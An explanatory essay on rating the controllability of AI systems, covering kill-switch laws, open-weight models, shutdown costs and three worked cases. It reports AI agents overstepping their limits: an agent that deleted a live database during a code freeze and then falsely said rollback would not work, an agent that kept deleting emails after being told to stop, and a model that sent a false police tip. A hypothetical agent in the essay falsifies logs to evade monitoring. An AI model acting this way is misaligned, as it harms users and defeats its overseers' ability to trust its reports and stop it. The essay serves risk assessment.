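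An open-weight model is a set of files. Once somebody has downloaded them, the developer can remove the files from its website or withdraw the licence, but neither step deletes the downloaded copy or stops it from running. If people have downloaded 10,000 copies and governments find and delete 99.9% of them, ten remain, and anyone who has one can make more. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues warn that the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

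Some open-weight systems can still be controlled. If company A's agent used an open-weight model, the engineer could still revoke the agent's password after a minute. But neither the developer nor a government could stop all the copies of the model, which matters most when someone is misusing a copy on purpose. For an accident at a well-run company, an assessor might give the same q to a hosted and an open-weight model.

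Anthropic shut down two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export-control order, received at 5:21 pm on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using the models. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and could not immediately separate the affected users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone.

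This shows that a government can have a hosted model switched off within hours when the developer cooperates and the model isn't resisting. It is much weaker evidence about a developer that refuses or a system that has copied itself elsewhere. It also shows that a shutdown can be imprecise, since an order about foreigners led to Americans losing access. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the company had restored access by 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

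### The cost of stopping

The June shutdown disrupted businesses that had done nothing wrong. NDTV quotes the head of an Indian security company as saying that his country's businesses had learned that "a single foreign government's decision had become their outage". CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning of far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks in Europe and the UK.

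Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, describe AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, transport safety and communications networks. They expect AI to displace human workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. AI's data centres in turn need power, water and telecommunications. Closing a data centre could disable software that a utility needs to keep the power on.

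The cost of stopping a system makes people hesitate, often for good reason. Suppose an alarm suggests that a hospital's AI system is faulty. Stopping it would cost $2 million in cancelled treatment and emergency staffing, but would prevent $20 million of harm if the alarm is genuine. Stopping is worthwhile on average if the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 2/20, or 10%. If the hospital has lost the staff who could work without the system, stopping might cost $8 million, which would raise the threshold to 40%.

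If the evidence starts at 2% and strengthens by two percentage points an hour, the first hospital stops its system after 4 hours and the second after 19. Both managers follow the same rule and have working switches. Dependence makes a shutdown more disruptive and delays it, so an assessor has to include both effects.

Sienicki and Sienicki provide a way to describe this. They define control capacity as the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. They then compare it with the systems' capabilities:

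gap = AI capability − control capacity.

They list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. By their definition, the second hospital has less control capacity than the first, because an institution that cannot cope without a system is less able to interrupt it. The gap between capability and control capacity is therefore wider at the second hospital, even though the system's capability is the same.

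Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so an assessor cannot subtract one from the other. They add that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, since the existing safeguards may have had a comfortable margin. The idea is still a useful reminder to consider both the switch and what the organisation would do in the hours after using it.

Organisations can reduce the disruption from a shutdown by preparing for it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, argues that they need a plan for any shutdown. Chandrakant Agrawal, a software executive quoted by NDTV, recommends mapping which business processes depend on AI and building systems that can switch between providers. A second provider helps only if it is separate, because two products that use the same underlying model would both stop working if that model were shut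 down. A hospital could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would protect it from an order like the one in June. But neither the developer nor the government could quickly stop that model if the hospital failed to.

The companies running the systems have their own reasons to hesitate before shutting them down. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch" even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and weakens its competitive position. The risk that a company won't act is greatest when it pays for the shutdown and other people bear most of the harm from continuing. Suppose stopping would cost a company $5 million, while continuing would cost it $1 million and outsiders $50 million. The company would save $4 million by continuing, but the total loss would be $51 million instead of $5 million.

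### Proposals for mandatory kill switches

In 2026, politicians in the United States and the UK proposed laws that would require companies to be able to shut systems down, or let governments order a shutdown. The table compares the two main proposals with the order the US government used in June.

| Measure | Who decides | What stops | Grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to two models; in practice, everyone's | A suspected way round Fable 5's safeguards | Lifted by 1 July |
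| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A powerful AI system, which the developer may have to slow down, suspend or shut down | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Still in committee in mid-September |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Secretary of State | Data centres and computer systems | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | Opposed by the government |

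The American bill would also require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* gives the figures for deaths and damage. The bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model above a certain size, and defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The maximum fine would be severe for a company earning $500 million a year, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might be able to afford to defy an order for a few days.

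In the UK, the MP Alex Sobel worked on his amendment with the campaign group ControlAI, whose *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the shutdown power as a last resort. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. In *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, Chen (2026) reported that the governor had issued an executive order calling for an expert panel to develop new safety measures.

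Supporters argue that nobody should have to improvise in an emergency. Lieu complains that the government currently has no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. His bill would restrict a system first and shut it down only if nothing less would work. His office cites the June order, for which officials had to use an ill-suited export law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the bill, points out that no law guarantees that a developer can shut down its own most powerful systems. Another supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, expects the requirement to help business, because customers will trust a product that its maker can stop. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, found that the UK government lacks the powers it would need to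 intervene in a crisis and that current safeguards rely heavily on voluntary commitments.

Critics doubt that such a switch would work, and some think it would be dangerous. The UK government rejected the idea in September, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not prevent its development or misuse elsewhere (BBC report, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from systems created in the United States. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that the image of a single switch is too simple for such a complex web of technologies. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a switch would itself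 cause a catastrophe. For example, a hostile government or a criminal could take over the shutdown mechanism and use it to disable every hospital and bank that relies on the model.

The UK government's objection is strong against a model that runs abroad, but it does not address a dangerous system running in a British data centre, which is the case the amendment would cover. There is a real risk that someone will abuse the switch, but its size depends on the design. A mechanism that one official can operate remotely is easier to abuse than one that requires the developer's staff to act on a signed order.

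Both sides also tend to discuss the switch without saying whether the developer hosts the model, licenses copies of it or publishes its weights. A legal requirement would be most effective for hosted models, where it would make developers maintain and demonstrate an ability that many of them already have. It would be much less effective for licensed copies, and a developer cannot maintain that ability over weights it has published. Applying the requirement to every copy would in effect prohibit companies from publishing the weights of the models the law covered. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

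Some engineers would build the control into the chips. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. The authorities could then stop a runaway system without finding it, by ceasing to send the messages. But if one missed message halted a chip and 0.01% of messages went missing, each chip would stop by mistake about 53 times a year. Allowing ten missed messages in a row would nearly eliminate these false stops if the losses were independent, but it could delay a real shutdown by up to ten minutes. The countries that have such chips would also have to agree on the scheme, or a system could run on chips without the control.

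### Who decides, what stops and on what evidence

Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

An official with emergency powers can act quickly but may use them against a company for political reasons. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers suspected the Trump administration of using the June order to punish Anthropic, with which it was already in a dispute over military uses of AI. Others thought the company had invited the order by describing its own models as dangerous. A court is a better safeguard against abuse but may take days to act. One compromise would let an official order a short suspension that lapses unless a court extends it.

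What officials shut down affects how many other people lose service. Closing an account may affect one customer, while disabling a model may affect hundreds of millions of people. Closing a data centre also disrupts every unrelated company that uses the building. Officials should order the shutdown of the smallest target that would end the harm, but they can only do this if they know where the system is running and which accounts it uses.

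Evidence is the hardest of the three, because waiting for proof delays action. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way to get around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could do what the government was worried about. The company does think the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

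A threshold based on damage is clearer but may be reached late. In the doubling example, the harm does not reach $100 million until about 61 hours after the fault begins. If $10 billion is at stake, officials would then have about 40 hours before all of it is lost. That may be enough time to shut down a hosted model, but not one whose shutdown requires a court order and the cooperation of ten network providers. The American bill's other ground, loss of control, could allow earlier action, although people disagree about what counts as loss of control.

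Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A market restriction could make a cooperative company withdraw a hosted model from Europe, but it would not stop the model from running elsewhere or retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. An assessor should therefore treat it as a way to limit future use rather than as an emergency stop.

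Legal powers also achieve little if nobody has prepared to use them. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no common framework for governments and companies to analyse such incidents. It warned that containment might fail if a system gained significant control over resources before anyone detected the risk, and that open models are harder to monitor because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

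Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition and criteria for detection, consider mandatory incident reports and track computing resources better. They want developers to set out who must tell whom as an incident gets worse, to practise this regularly and to prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Governments can practise too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as senior US national security officials and recommended a response to an AI crisis.

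An assessor can ask the company whose system they are rating for similar preparation. The company should be able to name the person who can shut down each copy, the evidence that person needs before acting, and the date of the last full rehearsal, which should include a period of working without the system. If the company can point only to a law that allows the government to intervene, the assessor should rate the risk as if nobody outside the company will shut the system down in time.

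## Rating three cases from start to finish

An assessor can combine the estimates about people, system and infrastructure in seven steps:

1. Name the harm and the people who must be able to stop it.
2. Estimate how the harm grows over time and when the point of no return comes.
3. Estimate the four parts of the time to stop: detection, decision, action and the delay before the action works.
4. Estimate how often the stop works before the point of no return.
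5. Rate severity twice, once as if nobody intervenes and once with intervention.
6. Record the basis for each figure: measured (from a test or a dated record), reported (from somebody's account), calculated or assumed.
7. List the changes that would force a new rating, such as a new permission, a new model or the departure of the only person with the password.

Unless the stop has been tested, the assessor uses the severity figure without intervention as the rating. If it has been tested, the assessor uses the lowest success rate that the results support with 95% confidence, such as 86% after 20 successes in 20 trials.

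The procedure rates severity, so likelihood still needs its own estimate. All the dollar figures in the three cases are assumptions.

### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had blogged about Replit on 12 July (AI Incident Database, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). Within a week, the agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It did this during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing without Lemkin's approval.

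The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July. But in a post from that day, quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin says it happened "yesterday", so 17 July is more likely.

Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, would not work. He seems to have believed it at first. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. An assessor should therefore never use an agent's answer as evidence of what people can undo.

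The agent's claim that it destroyed "months of work in seconds" also needs checking. Deletion in seconds is plausible, because one command can delete a database. But Lemkin headed his post "Day 9" of the experiment, so it is doubtful that months of work were lost, though some of the records may have been older. The table therefore uses an assumed rebuilding time of 9 to 90 days, at $500 a day.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
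|---|---|---|
| Harm | Permanent loss of the records | Reported |
| Who must be able to stop it | Lemkin or Replit | Assumed |
| Point of no return for stopping the agent | Seconds after the first command | Reported, by the agent |
| Time to detect | 1 minute to 12 hours | Assumed |
| Time to decide and act | 1 to 10 minutes | Assumed |
| Time for the action to work | Seconds | Assumed |
| Chance of stopping the agent in time | About 0% | Calculated |
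| Chance of restoring the data | At least 5% | Calculated from one reported success |
| Severity if nobody intervenes | $4,500 to $45,000 | Assumed |
| Severity if somebody restores the data | $500 to $1,500 (1 to 3 days' work) | Assumed |
| Rating under the rule | $4,300 to $43,000 | Calculated |
| What would force a new rating | A change to the agent's access or to the rollback | |

The ability to stop the agent doesn't lower the rating, because the deletion was over before anyone could have reacted. Restoring the data worked, but it lowers the rating very little, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. If Replit restored a test database in 20 out of 20 attempts, the assessor could use a success rate of 86%, and the rating would fall to between about $1,100 and $7,600.

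The code freeze should not count as a stop, because the agent could still delete the database. A careless assessor who counted it as a stop that works 95% of the time would have calculated an expected loss of only $225 to $2,250. In the table, this mistake would appear as a precise percentage with "assumed" beside it.

Specialists can also overestimate how well an instruction will control an agent. Fortune (2026) describes an AI agent that began bulk-deleting emails from the account of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that agents work as intended. She had told it not to act without her approval. It kept deleting emails despite her repeated orders to stop, and she had to cut it off by other means.

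After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating development and live databases, improved its rollback, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Each change calls for a new rating. Separating the databases makes a deletion less likely, and the better rollback makes one less severe. An assessor can credit both once somebody has tested them.

### The false murder tip

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for tips, where the model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description in the area. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company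 as saying that its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

The notification email went to the police department's spam folder, and the tip never reached investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and shut down the test process that day, but did not tell the police until 7 October.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
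|---|---|---|
| Harm | Detectives waste time or question an innocent person | Assumed |
| Who must be able to stop it | Anthropic, which can end the test; the police, who can discard the tip | Reported |
| Point of no return | When a detective acts on the tip, which never happened | Reported |
| Time to detect | 72 days | Measured |
| Time to decide and act | Under a day to end the test; 9 days to tell the police | Measured |
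| Time for the action to work | Under a day | Assumed |
| Chance of a stop in time | No credit | No test |
| Severity if nobody intervenes | Up to $4,000 (40 hours of police time), plus any harm to a suspect | Assumed |
| Severity with intervention | The same | No test |
| What would force a new rating | New internet access, new instructions about forms or a test of the monitoring | |

The severity is low because the tip was vague and had no name or contact details, so it would have been hard to follow up. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That describes the harm fairly, but the detection was very poor.

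Severity and difficulty of detection need separate scores. Suppose an assessor scores each from 1 to 10 and multiplies them. A slight harm that is hard to detect (2 × 9) gets 18, and so does a grave harm that is easy to detect (9 × 2). The first mainly needs better monitoring and the second mainly needs limits on what the system can do, but an assessor who sees only the 18 can't tell which is needed.

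Detection time also matters for other risks. A fault causing $10,000 of harm an hour would cost about $17 million if it went unnoticed for 72 days. In August, while the tip was still undiscovered, Anthropic's agents submitted 19 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, according to press accounts collected in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The department processed none of them.

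Detection can take even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of models breaking into real organisations' systems. The scan left out some transcripts from tests with internet access, and Anthropic did not discover a fourth case, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It published that result 19 days before it found the false tip, so a search that rules out serious incidents may still miss minor ones.

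Novaknown reports that Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving the tests it considered lower-risk until last. That order was reasonable, but it made detection slowest in the tests where nobody expected trouble. Anyone who read the tip could have recognised the problem within a minute, but an assessor would have had to imagine a best-case operator, with an engineer reading the logs every morning, to write "one day" for detection.

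The spam folder doesn't count toward controllability either, because officials did not explain why the tip went there, and we can't assume the next one would. The police said their safeguards, including human review, limited the damage, but no person reviewed this tip, so the incident is not evidence that human review works.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier built for other failures, namely attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It automatically blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to have internet access, so the classifier might not have caught the tip. It would need a separate test on false form submissions before it could lower this rating.

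### The licensed cyber agent

The third case is the hypothetical licensing example from Colgan and colleagues. A mid-sized firm runs a cyber agent on rented data-centre space, and the model's developer cannot shut the agent down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials through the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

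The table assumes that the agent breaks into 50 organisations a week, up to 1,000 in total, and that each loses between $100,000 and $1 million.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Payments and disruption at the organisations | Scenario |
| Who must be able to stop it | The firm or the data centre; the developer cannot | Scenario |
| Point of no return | Week 20, when the agent has reached all 1,000 | Calculated |
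| Time to detect | 3 to 8 weeks | Assumed |
| Time to decide | 1 to 7 days | Assumed |
| Time to act | 1 hour if the data centre agrees; up to 14 days with a court order | Assumed |
| Time for the action to work | Minutes to 3 days | Assumed |
| Total time to stop | 22 to 80 days | Calculated |
| Chance that the stop works | 20% to 70% | Assumed |
| Severity if nobody intervenes | $100 million to $1 billion | Calculated |
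| Severity if the stop works | $16 million to $570 million | Calculated |
| Rating under the rule | $100 million to $1 billion | No test |
| What would force a new rating | Logs that the agent cannot alter, a remote shutdown function or new permissions | |

If the assessor used the assumed chances of success instead of the rule, the expected loss would be between about $41 million and $914 million. The rule makes little difference at the upper end because a stop after 80 days prevents less than half the harm, and the assessor expects it to work only one time in five.

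Faster detection would help more. If the firm noticed the agent after one week instead of eight, the longest time to stop would fall from 80 days to 31, and the highest loss with a working stop would fall from about $570 million to $220 million. The firm would need evidence that did not pass through the agent, such as the data centre's own record of network traffic.

The false logs make it easy to count one safeguard several times. Suppose the firm has a dashboard, an automatic alarm and a weekly audit, and each misses 20% of incidents when the logs are accurate. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only 0.8% of those incidents. But if all three rely on the agent's logs and the agent falsifies them in half of incidents, all three miss about 50%. An assessor can spot this mistake by checking whether several safeguards in the table depend on the same data.

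Colgan and colleagues identify four reasons why the usual ways of stopping a system might all fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the system may have compromised the controls, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. False logs alone could prevent that agreement, because the firm would see no reason to act.

A company could test part of this by having a security team falsify the logs in a drill and measuring how long staff take to notice, but the team might be easier to catch than the agent. Scribner reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them, so even a successful drill would justify only limited credit.

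### No credit without a test

Anthropic applied a similar rule to itself after the false tip. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), it turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviours like these". This was a condition for restoring access rather than a way to rate severity, but Anthropic also did not rely on the safeguards before confirming that they worked. Van Eikema Hommes's proposal is more similar, since it would rate car hazards by severity alone when there are no valid data on controllability.

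The rule exists mainly because wrongly giving credit can do more harm than wrongly withholding it. An assessor who wrongly withholds credit may cause a company to spend money on a test or delay a useful product, but one who wrongly gives it may not find out until the stop fails in an emergency. The company is also usually the only party that can run the test, and it has little reason to do so if an untested stop already lowers its rating.

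A test counts only if it involves the actual system, the setting where people use it and the kind of fault in the table. It must also have been run after the last change that would require a new rating.

There is a serious argument against such a strict rule. Company A's password probably works most of the time, so zero is almost certainly the wrong estimate for it. Suppose one agent could do $1 million of harm and has an untested stop that actually works 90% of the time, while another could do $500,000 of harm and has no stop. Under the rule, the first agent looks twice as bad, but its expected loss is about $100,000, compared with $500,000 for the second. A company that followed the rule could therefore spend its safety budget on the wrong agent.

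This objection is right about budgets. An assessor should therefore record a best estimate beside the rating, as in the table for the cyber agent, and the company should use that estimate to decide where to spend money. The stricter rating is better for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use, because that decision should not depend on a stop that nobody has tried.

The rule is also unfair to stops that are hard to test, because some good ones will never get the credit they deserve. Nobody can cut the power to a working hospital 20 times as a test, and a government cannot rehearse a real court order against a company that refuses to obey. People can test parts of these stops, for instance by shutting down a data centre during planned maintenance or timing how long officials take to reach a judge. An assessor can learn from those results how long each part takes, but not how often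 the whole stop would work.

The rule may also hurt small companies. Revoking a password 20 times might take an afternoon, but 20 surprise drills with staff could take months, and a large company can afford them more easily. Because the rule rewards passing, some companies will test an easy fault at a quiet time. Letting an outsider choose the fault and the time would reduce that problem but make each drill more expensive.

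A company can avoid much of this expense when the harm would be tolerable even if nobody intervened. One vague tip to the police is rated a slight harm without any credit for controllability, so the company doesn't need to run 20 drills. The firm with the cyber agent has a much stronger reason to pay for the tests, because the harm could be rated at up to $1 billion.

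## Whether controllability is too vague to rank risks

A sceptic could accept every figure in the three cases and still argue that controllability should not be used to rank risks. Two assessors who agree on all the facts can rank two risks in opposite orders, because one asks whether people can stop the harm and the other asks whether they can undo it. A controllability score may also only repeat part of the severity score. Assessors usually give it as a word or a class number, then multiply it as if it were a measurement. They often disagree about the score, their employers gain from a low one, and a capable system might make it out of date after the test. Even a fully accurate score might measure the wrong thing, since people could keep the power to switch off every AI system and still lose influence over how they live.

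### Stopping and undoing can give opposite rankings

Suppose two agents are equally likely to develop a fault, and either fault would do $1 million of harm if nobody intervened. A clinic's agent starts sending patients' letters to the wrong addresses. Staff would stop it in time in 95% of cases, but they could undo only 5% of the harm, because strangers who have read a diagnosis can't be made to forget it. An accounting agent starts filing invoices under the wrong codes for 400 customers. Staff would stop it in time in only 20% of cases, but a log would let them undo 95% of the harm.

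The table shows the expected loss per fault, assuming that a timely stop prevents all the harm.

| Agent | Counting only the stop | Counting only the repair | Counting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' letters | $50,000 | $950,000 | $47,500 |
| Invoices | $800,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |

The invoice agent looks sixteen times worse than the letter agent if "controllable" means people can stop the harm, but the letter agent looks nineteen times worse if it means people can reverse it. If we count both, the two agents look about equally bad.

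The definition of loss of control can change a ranking in the same way. Stix and colleagues suggest that a system that cheats to get a high score on a test arguably counts under the EU's Code of Practice, because its user cannot reliably direct it. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is at least as broad, since it includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Suppose one coding tool cheats 200 times a year, and another system escapes once and costs billions to remove. If risks are ranked by number of incidents, the coding tool is 200 times worse under this reading of the Code. Under the 2026 wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, only the escape counts, because regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

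Other industries have no standard definition of "loss of control" to borrow. Stix and colleagues found that the term can refer to unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity, to a car turning away from the driver's intended path, and to a missing radioactive source in the nuclear industry.

The best reply is to stop using one word for several quantities. Once both assessors report the chance of a timely stop and the share of harm that people can undo, they get the same two figures in the last column. This part of the objection applies to an undefined rating of "high controllability", but not to a rating with a stated definition. Even then, ratings from several companies can be combined into one ranking only if all the companies use the same definitions.

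### Whether controllability adds anything to severity

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that if two scales always show the same value, an assessor needs only one. He adds that many methods leave out control, on the grounds that a lower probability or impact can represent it.

Apollo's chart cannot show whether persistence is a useful separate factor. It uses one dollar estimate for both axes, so its points form a straight diagonal line either way.

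Separating the two would take records of real incidents that list the harm per hour while the system was running, the time taken to stop it and the total loss. The total alone is not enough, because a fault that costs $10,000 an hour for 50 hours and one that costs $500,000 for a single hour both end at $500,000, but only the first would have been much cheaper with a faster stop. A researcher could check whether the incidents with the highest hourly harm also took longest to stop. Hourly harm would account for about 90% of the variation in stopping times if the correlation was 0.95, so a separate score would add little, but only 9% if the correlation was 0.3.

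The quantities do not always rise and fall together. The false murder tip did slight harm and went undetected for 72 days, while the deletion of a live database took seconds. Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens.

A partial correlation causes a different problem, which researchers have studied in counter-terrorism. Several methods for protecting American infrastructure multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes vulnerability as the probability that protective systems fail to contain a hazardous event, which is close to the chance that an attempt to stop an AI system fails. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making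 Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argue that these correlations can reverse its rankings.

The flood defences of New Orleans show how such a correlation can arise. Engineers built them to withstand hurricanes up to a chosen severity, and the defences failed in Hurricane Katrina. A shutdown procedure might also work for small faults and fail for large ones. Suppose that in each of two agents, nine in ten faults would cost $100,000 if nobody stopped them and one in ten would cost $10 million, for an average of $1.09 million.

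| Agent | Stop fails for small faults | Stop fails for large faults | Average chance of failure | Average loss × average chance | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 82% | 10% | $109,000 | $821,800 |
| Q | 20% | 20% | 20% | $218,000 | $218,000 |

Multiplying the averages makes Q look twice as dangerous as P, although P's expected loss is nearly four times Q's. Leaving out controllability would not help, because the two agents would then look identical. The sceptic is right that controllability is not an independent factor, but in this example the dependence means that an assessor needs to estimate the chance of a successful stop separately for small and large faults.

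Severity figures can also already reflect some control. Drivers often brake or steer enough to make a crash less serious without avoiding it, and Ellims and Monkhouse point out that ISO 26262 has no concept of partial control. They cite a study of crashes at more than 80 km/h in which 87% of vehicles changed speed by less than 40 km/h during the collision. An engineer who takes severity from crash records and then lowers the rating because drivers can react may count the same braking twice. They suggest that worst-case severity would fit best if the standard recognised partial control. For AI, that means starting from the harm that would occur if nobody intervened.

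### Multiplying scores can reverse a ranking

Controllability classes, like school grades, form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. Krisper explains that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale, although risk assessors routinely do both.

Suppose an assessor scores the loss expected if nobody stops the system from 1 to 5, where 3 means $100,000 to $1 million and 4 means $1 million to $10 million. The assessor then scores the chance that an attempt to stop it fails, where 1 means below 1%, 2 means 1% to 10%, and 3 means above 10%, and multiplies the two scores.

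| Agent | Unchecked loss | Chance that the stop fails | Multiplied score | Expected loss per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | $200,000 (scores 3) | 12% (scores 3) | 9 | $24,000 |
| Payments | $8 million (scores 4) | 9% (scores 2) | 8 | $720,000 |

The scheduling agent ranks first, although the payments agent's expected loss is thirty times as large. Adding the scores, as ISO 26262 in effect does, gives both agents a total of 6. Addition suits these scales better because each step represents a factor of ten. But each band also spans a factor of ten, so two agents with identical scores could still differ in expected loss by a factor of about 100.

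Scales that start at zero can be worse because, as Krisper warns, multiplying by a zero makes the total zero whatever the other scores are. If an assessor scored "controllable in general" as 0, a fault that could kill thousands of people would get a total of 0.

These errors can also occur with published scales. In an example that Krisper takes from Cox, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, an earlier version of the American military standard, both leaks would arguably count as frequent. The small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, but they get a medium rating because each one is negligible, while the ten-pound spill gets a high rating.

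*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It also showed that a matrix can be worse than random when one factor tends to fall as the other rises. Severity and the chance that a stop fails could be related this way across systems, because companies have the most reason to build good stops for their most dangerous products.

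A simplified version of Cox's argument shows how this happens. Suppose severity and the chance of failure both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the chance of failure is always 0.75 minus the severity. A system with a severity of 0.6 has a 0.15 chance of failure. It is rated medium because one score is high and the other is low, and its true risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A system with 0.375 on both is rated low because both scores are low, but its true risk is about 0.14. On these assumptions, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low, so a company that dealt with the medium risks first would always choose wrongly.

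Matrices may rank real risks better than Cox's warning suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the warning on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), which is the condition the warning depends on. The matrix still put the real infections in the right order, and the team produced a reversal only by adding invented infections that fitted the trend. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. However, almost all the real infections fell in the lowest band, which covered a thousandfold range of risk, so few of them could have been put in the wrong order.

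Assessors can answer Cox by keeping the original numbers. An assessor who knows that a stop fails 12% of the time and that $200,000 is at stake can multiply those figures and doesn't need scores. If the assessor doesn't know them, converting a guess into a class makes it look more solid without adding information.

### Whether assessors agree

Experts can disagree widely about controllability even when they see the same facts. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (2017), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues asked twelve people experienced in car safety assessment to rate two hazards of a small driverless pod. The pod had a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel. The participants worked in three groups over four rounds. In the second round, two groups rated a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist C, the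 second-strictest level, while the third group rated it QM, three levels lower.

Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules for turning speeds, distances and times into severity and controllability classes. They expected the ratings to converge, but the controllability ratings varied more than before for both hazards. In the last round, all three groups gave unintended braking level A, but they reached it through different scores. One group rated the hazard's severity higher than the other two did, so it must have rated exposure or controllability lower.

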